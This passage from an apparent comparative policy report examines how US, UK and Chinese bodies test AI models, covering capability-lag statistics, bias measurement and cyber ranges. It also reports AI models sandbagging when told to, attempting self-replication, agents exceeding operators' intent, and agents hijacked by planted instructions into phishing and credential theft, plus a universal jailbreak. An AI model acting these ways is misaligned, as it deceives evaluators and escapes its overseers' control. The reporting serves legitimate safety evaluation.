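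CAISI got its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because of an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, it covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents and leaves existing laws as they are.

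Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, but under the order the word covers even a customer-service chatbot. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December Trump defended the term as more accurate, saying the technology is "not artificial, it's super" and might sometimes be "too super". Some agencies were still writing "AI" at that point, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

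The order is a nearly pure case of framing, since it renames the technology without changing it. So far it seems to have had little effect on what officials test. But it makes the record harder to follow, because a statute on "artificial intelligence" and an agency report on "SI" may now deal with the same systems. A study like Guo and Zhang's, which traces terms through policy texts, would have to treat the two terms as one or it would wrongly find that the subject had changed.

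### DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks

The Action Plan directed CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security weaknesses and foreign influence that might come with rivals' models. CAISI's first major report under the plan, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises, follows that list closely. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

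| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions |
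| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models 8% |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

In a hijacking test, evaluators hide an instruction in material that an agent reads while it works for someone else. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model ignores its safety training. Both vulnerabilities are serious for any company that wants to build on DeepSeek, and the jailbreaking gap is too wide to be a quirk of the test.

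In the same test, American models answered about one in twelve overtly malicious requests when attackers used a common jailbreaking technique. A regulator that framed AI as a safety issue might have put that figure in the headline and asked the developers to lower it. CAISI's report uses it as the baseline for DeepSeek's 94%. Lutnick said of the report that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

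Unlike the other figures, the adoption figure measures success. In Japan a rise in downloads would be good news about the public's use of AI, but the CAISI report treats a rise in downloads of Chinese models as a danger, because it exposes more people to their flaws and means that China is gaining ground. The percentage should also be read with care. The count starts from a low base, because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025.

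### Scoring a model's politics

The test of political narratives has few equivalents in Western testing. CAISI developed it further in an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Evaluators ask a model a set of questions and compare its answers with CCP talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of talking points that the model's answer to each question agrees with, averaged over all the questions. For example, if a question about Taiwan has four talking points and the model's answer agrees with one of them, the model scores 25% on that question.

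Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and minimally in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that these figures cannot be compared with those in its September report, because CAISI has since added questions and talking points.

The difference between languages is the most useful part of the result. An American firm that tested the model only in English would find little to worry about, while its Chinese-speaking customers would get noticeably different answers. The score depends heavily on who writes the list of talking points and who decides whether an answer agrees with one. It also covers only one government's propaganda. CAISI's reports contain no score for agreement with American official positions, although American officials also have views about what models should say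 on political subjects. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Chinese regulators also test models for political content, and they would take a high CCP alignment score as a sign that the model works properly.

### How CAISI arrives at eight months

Capability lag is the measure that best fits this framing. In May 2026, CAISI reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the successor to the models it had tested the previous autumn, lagged the American frontier by about eight months.

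The calculation is based on item response theory, which psychologists use to mark exams. When students sit different papers, raw percentages are misleading because one paper may be harder than another. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for its comparison over time, and gave equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

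Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals difficulty, then θ − δ is 0 and the model has a 50% chance. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases above difficulty and falls towards 0% as ability drops below it.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is

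e^(θ₁ − δ) ÷ e^(θ₂ − δ) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The advantage of one model over another is therefore the same on every task, in terms of odds, whatever the task's difficulty.

CAISI rates AI models' abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap conventionally means a tenfold difference in odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points.

odds ratio = 10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

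CAISI's rule of thumb, that each 200 points triples the odds, is slightly rounded and gives a ratio of about 12.5. Each score also has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly be between about 11 and 18.

A ratio of 14 compares the models' odds of success, not how many tasks they solve. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 and it succeeds 14 ÷ 15, or 93%, of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99% of the time, and few users would notice the difference.

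Finally, CAISI converted the gap from points to months. It plotted the scores of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek V4's level. They had done so with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier. The lag in months depends on how fast American models improve as well as on the gap in points. American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month. At half that rate, the same 460 points would have meant a lag of 16 months.

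At 58 points a month, the margin of error on DeepSeek V4's score equals about two weeks of progress, but the choice of benchmarks makes a much larger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Two months and eight months are therefore both defensible estimates of the model's lag, and choosing between them depends on which set of tests deserves more trust.

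CAISI has good answers to that question. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of them, CAISI's own software test PortBench and a restricted version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that developers had not been able to train on. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability being tested. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of science questions, so it is unlikely to have set the model up badly.

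The single score still conceals a good deal, as a selection of the results behind it makes plain.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
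| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and trailed it badly in hacking and abstract reasoning. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so DeepSeek V4 has the same 199-point disadvantage in every domain. CAISI says it chose this version of the theory for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. That is a reasonable choice for ranking models, but an official who wanted to know whether Chinese models were catching up in hacking would learn more from the first row than the last.

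The gap also looks smaller in the raw percentages than a ratio of 14 suggests. Even on the hacking challenges, where the gap is widest, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are about five times DeepSeek V4's. On the science questions they are less than three times as high. This is partly because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail, and pooling such tasks shrinks the ratio.

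For the cost comparison in the same report, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price and found only one, GPT-5.4 mini. The Chinese model was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than the American model's. The September report, seven months earlier, had found the American side cheaper. The framing led CAISI to ask who was cheaper, but CAISI published the answer even though it favoured China. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the centre exists to produce good news for American companies.

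### Discrimination and misinformation drop out

The administration has also tried to stop some kinds of measurement. It told NIST in the Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 to help organisations find and control the risks of their AI systems. The instruction comes under a heading about free speech and American values, where the administration argues that AI shapes how people learn and work, so the government should not use its influence to push "social engineering agendas" through AI.

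The framework is voluntary, so companies can keep testing for all of these things. It also treats harmful bias as a separate topic from workforce diversity, so the instruction does not explicitly tell anyone to stop looking for discrimination. But companies use the framework as a checklist and tend to stop funding work on items that are removed from it.

The retreat from the four-fifths rule affects discrimination more directly. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. The invented hiring tool in the chapter on the European Union had a ratio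 of 0.70, and it would have had to select at least 48 of the 100 women to reach four-fifths.

The rule is a screening device and does not settle a case. Officials may discount a larger gap if the numbers are small, and may act on a smaller one if it is statistically and practically significant. An employer can still defend a procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

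In April 2025 Trump signed an order called *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal term for neutral practices with unequal effects. Trump argues that such rules push employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. The order did not itself withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and a president cannot repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which lets workers sue over unequal effects. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore still calculate the guidelines' ratio of selection rates between groups, but federal officials have much less reason to.

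Testing for unequal outcomes matters more for hiring software than for human managers, because nobody can question software about its motives. The US government has had a numerical threshold for such outcomes, the four-fifths rule, since 1978. The EU still has no equivalent, but the US government has told its officials to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes.

### The halt to publication

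A month after the DeepSeek V4 report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June 2026. CAISI could still test models internally and work with other agencies. Some others in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 9 June, and Gizmodo summarised it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

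The executive order shifts federal testing towards the intelligence services. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

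The government finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Trump asked leading companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether they do. No general federal law requires these companies to report incidents, although California and some other states have passed such laws.

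Officials have a reasonable case for secrecy. The halt came as they grew worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed report on a model's abilities in those fields which model to use and what to ask it for. Published test questions also lose their value because developers can train models on them. Companies may share unreleased models more readily if they trust the government to keep quiet. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June national security memorandum that directs agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

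Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to part of this case in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but he pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed the weaknesses of Chinese models and helped American firms avoid them. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" so that outside researchers and companies could build on its work. Budd and the officials who imposed the halt both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether public comparisons help the country more than they help its enemies.

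Other critics worry more about the centre's independence. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, a suspicion that secrecy makes hard to confirm or dispel. Supporters of the arrangement think it might bring the centre more prominence and money. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that agency cuts, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

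Security concerns justify withholding much, but probably less than the administration has withheld. In its DeepSeek V4 report, CAISI had already shown that it could publish a model's score on PortBench while keeping the tasks private. The testing framework describes procedure, and it is difficult to see how an attacker would benefit from learning which agency examines a model and for how long. The danger is greatest in the hacking abilities of American models, and tests of those abilities are now classified. Under this report's definition, that is a measurement gap even if the tests are excellent.

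### Chemistry questions and a draft on uplift

Some federal work on measurement remains public. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform for grading models with data that only it holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, which began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a test of "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that can be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with.

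DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis methods. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier benchmarks had relied on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. Scale wanted realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, since the same process may produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale kept the data private so developers could not train on it.

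Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models disagreed widely with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is more useful for safety than an accuracy score because it suggests that the models' refusals have little to do with the actual danger.

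Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, but DualChem does not directly measure this uplift. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly might help a novice a great deal, or hardly at all if the difficulty lies in the laboratory work. Researchers would have to run an uplift study to find out.

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a draft guide to that kind of evaluation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The government is thus still willing to discuss in public how to measure dangerous capabilities. Other governments and developers can use the method and outsiders can criticise it, but none of them can use it to check the American results while those results stay classified.

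## United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

The British government tests many of the dangerous AI abilities that American officials now measure in secret, and it publishes a good share of the results. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), focuses mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Other public bodies cover discrimination, errors in government software and harm to children, and they publish far fewer numbers.

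### The founding purpose

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. The ministerial foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity".

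Sunak wanted the government to examine AI models before legislating. In a speech that autumn, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The new institute would examine models for risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the most extreme risks. DSIT's founding plan also listed biased outputs among the effects on society that the institute would test for.

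### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the Labour government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

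Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of its tests, but the government did drop biased outputs, which had been in the founding plan. Campaigners against discrimination want the state to test models for bias, while people who fear censorship suspect that any official test of a model's answers will become a way of policing opinion. Excluding both subjects probably made the institute easier to defend at home and in Washington, where Lutnick linked AI safety work with censorship four months later.

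The institute kept its work on unintended dangers alongside its work on security, although its new name suggests a concern with hostile people. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Supporters of the narrow remit argue that a small expert body should test what only a state can test. A university researcher can check a public chatbot for sexism with an ordinary account, but very few people can test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that requires the developer's permission and the classified knowledge to judge the model's answers. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with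 access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Its technical staff of over 100 would be spread thinly if they took on every harm, and regulators already deal with discrimination. Developers might also share less with a body that passed judgment on their models' politics.

This is a strong argument for having the institute study weapons and hacking risks, but a weaker one for leaving out bias, because some tests for discrimination also require state involvement. Only the benefits department has the records to check whether its fraud software singles out particular groups, and few employers will share their hiring files with a university.

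The institute also relies on developers' goodwill, because it evaluates their models on a voluntary basis, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. The *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The European Commission, by contrast, now has legal powers to evaluate such models. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

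### Two years of test results

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of the trends it had seen in testing. The institute had by then studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally gave each model each task ten times. They used automatically graded questions, longer written assignments, simulated computer networks, expert attacks on safeguards and experiments with human volunteers. The institute keeps the details of dangerous tasks private. It says its aim is to show trends, not compare particular models or developers, whereas CAISI names and ranks the models it tests.

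| Subject | What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success on tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software | Success on tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
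| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

In biology, experts scored 38% on the questions, so a model that did 60% better in relative terms scored about 61%. Growing a virus takes practical skill as well as knowledge, so the institute also ran an uplift study. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% in the other group. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark lacks this comparison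 between people with and without a model. Writing feasible instructions is still some way from running a successful experiment, although the institute checked some of the instructions in a laboratory.

For hacking, the institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Experts estimate how long each task would take a person, and testers then look for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 the institute shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, this time for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision makes a large difference over a year:

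doubling every 8 months: 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times as long

doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times as long

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. The estimates depend on experts' guesses about how long the tasks would take people, and on how well the testers equip the model. When the institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Published scores may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

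The safeguards test measures the effort an attack takes because the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they had tested. If every defence eventually fails, the time an attacker needs is more useful to know than the share of malicious requests a model answers, which is the measure CAISI reports. Safeguards had improved unevenly, with the most progress against biological misuse. In a public competition, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

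The tests for loss of control are further from real conditions. Models did best at the early stages of self-replication, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and stay running. Testers also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some models could do this when told to, but by late 2025 the institute had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted. The institute also tracks how well people can monitor what models are doing.

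Its largest samples come from research on persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) recruited 76,977 people in Britain to discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and compared their opinions with those of a control group. The sample had to be large because the study compared many models and techniques, whose effects often differed by only a few points on a 100-point scale of opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

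The AI Security Institute was thus measuring how chatbots change political opinions, although it had promised to leave freedom of speech alone. The two are compatible because it measured how far a model could move people, not the opinions the model expressed, which CAISI scores in Chinese models. The Trends Report also found that more than a third of people in the UK had turned to AI for company or emotional support. An agency that cared only about attackers would have little reason to study this, so the institute's measurements are broader than its name suggests. They also overlap with the American ones. The institute estimates that leading open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

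### Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. Testers divide the attack into steps so they can measure how far a model gets, even if it never takes over the network. The Last Ones, an earlier British range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

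Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range to date, has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the results, which the institute published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

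| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Whether a model gets in no longer distinguishes the best models, so the range can compare them only on time and cost. Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, said he had expected the range to last much longer.

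Unlike real companies, Zero Energy had no security team watching its network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The error makes the perfect score less impressive, but if both models benefited from it, it would not explain why one always succeeded and the other always failed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. Testing without safeguards still makes sense under a security framing, because the institute's experts had found ways around every system's protections and a thief who stole a model could remove them.

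On the same day, the UK's cybersecurity authority turned the laboratory result into advice for companies. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concluded that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The advice came less than a week after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. The department took its online services down. Burnham told MPs that hackers had used AI tools, citing the speed and nature of the attack as evidence. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Burnham also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That suggests a real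 increase, though the count depends on victims reporting attacks and recognising AI's part in them.

### The letter of 29 November

Ministers had been paying more attention to loss of control since the summer. In September the AI minister told Parliament of several incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

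On 29 November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's research director, wrote to Burnham, who had the letter published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They made four main points, which Self (2026) quotes at length in *Burnham*. First, AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development. Second, it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Third, on the current course, capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain too. Fourth, they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

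They added that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. This makes the warning hard to test, because a lack of evidence would not count against it. The warning is also a good reason to measure research inside the companies, where a change would show first. The institute still depends on the companies for some of that information. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) includes Anthropic's own figure for August, when its models led 26% of the company's research under human supervision.

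Burnham answered on 30 November, when he read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He proposed four principles as the start of an international agreement:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
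- developers build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Prime Minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He hopes the G20 will agree to the standards in a "Manchester Compact". The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

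The response puts loss of control, the safety concern reflected in the institute's original name, at the centre of British policy, but leaves the institute's legal position much as it was. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing, but he announced no duty to accept it, and Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed to the weakness of voluntary openness when he told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

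### Who measures everyday harms

Discrimination is not among the four principles, and ministers regard it as a matter for existing law. In a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister answered a call for binding standards by saying that regulations already apply to AI where people use it, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government power to bring unregulated chatbots within the law. Each regulator therefore looks at AI within its own field.

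The main record of the state's own software is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Officials fill in a form for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly, and the government publishes the form online. They describe in plain language what the tool does and why, then detail the data, the human role in decisions, the risks and the tool's performance. The standard sets no common metric or pass mark, so two departments can describe the accuracy of similar tools in ways that aren't comparable.

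The government began piloting the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. It later extended the requirement to some other national bodies, but councils and police forces can choose whether to use it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2025), in *Use of AI in Government*, counted only 33 records on the register in January 2025, almost a year after the requirement began. Departments have added more since, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of tools the register covers without a complete list of the tools in use. An autumn 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gives a rough idea of the gap. Of the 87 public bodies that responded, 37% were already using AI.

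A department can also measure discrimination without telling the public. In 2024 the DWP analysed a machine-learning tool that flags requests for advance benefit payments as possibly fraudulent, and found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, after the campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. Officials withheld details such as which age groups the tool flagged more often, saying fraudsters could exploit them. They also argued that staff make the final decision on each payment. That may prevent a wrong refusal, but a claimant flagged unfairly still faces a delay.

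British officials have sometimes published precise figures on AI bias. In December 2025 the Home Office released tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, of the face-matching software that police use to search their database. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. These tests are evidence that bias is neither too political nor too vague for official bodies to measure.

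Private employers' tools are checked differently. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited companies that supply AI recruitment software and reported in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender and ethnicity from applicants' names. The companies accepted all of the regulator's almost 300 recommendations in full or in part. They had consented to the audits, which focused on how they handled data. An employer could not learn from the report whether a particular tool selected women at 70% of the men's rate.

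The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, mainly issues guidance and supports legal cases. It helped fund a claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black Uber Eats courier who lost access to the app after automated face checks failed to recognise him. He received a settlement in 2024, but the case did not produce an error rate for the software.

Ofcom, the media regulator, has most of the responsibility for children online. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires many online services to assess the risks they pose to children, and Ofcom can demand to see the assessments. Ofcom also runs large surveys. In 2023 it found that 79% of online 13- to 17-year-olds and 40% of children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI. These figures are useful for deciding where to look, but researchers would have to follow the same children over time to learn whether chatbots affect their schoolwork,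 sleep or friendships.

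## China: AI as a matter of state security, social stability and development

In China, a company must assess the safety of a chatbot that could influence public opinion and file a report with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. A published standard sets the pass marks for the assessment. British officials, by comparison, test the models that developers agree to show them, and companies selling hiring tools in Europe still have no published pass marks to meet.

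### Development and security together

Chinese policy treats AI as both a source of national strength and a possible threat to the state and social order. The national AI plan of 2017, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, aims to raise "comprehensive national power, and national competitiveness". The institute contrasts this sense of mission with the Western habit of treating AI as a risk, and argues that clear direction from the centre speeds up adoption. Its account describes the plan well but omits China's controls on AI. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, judge that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world.

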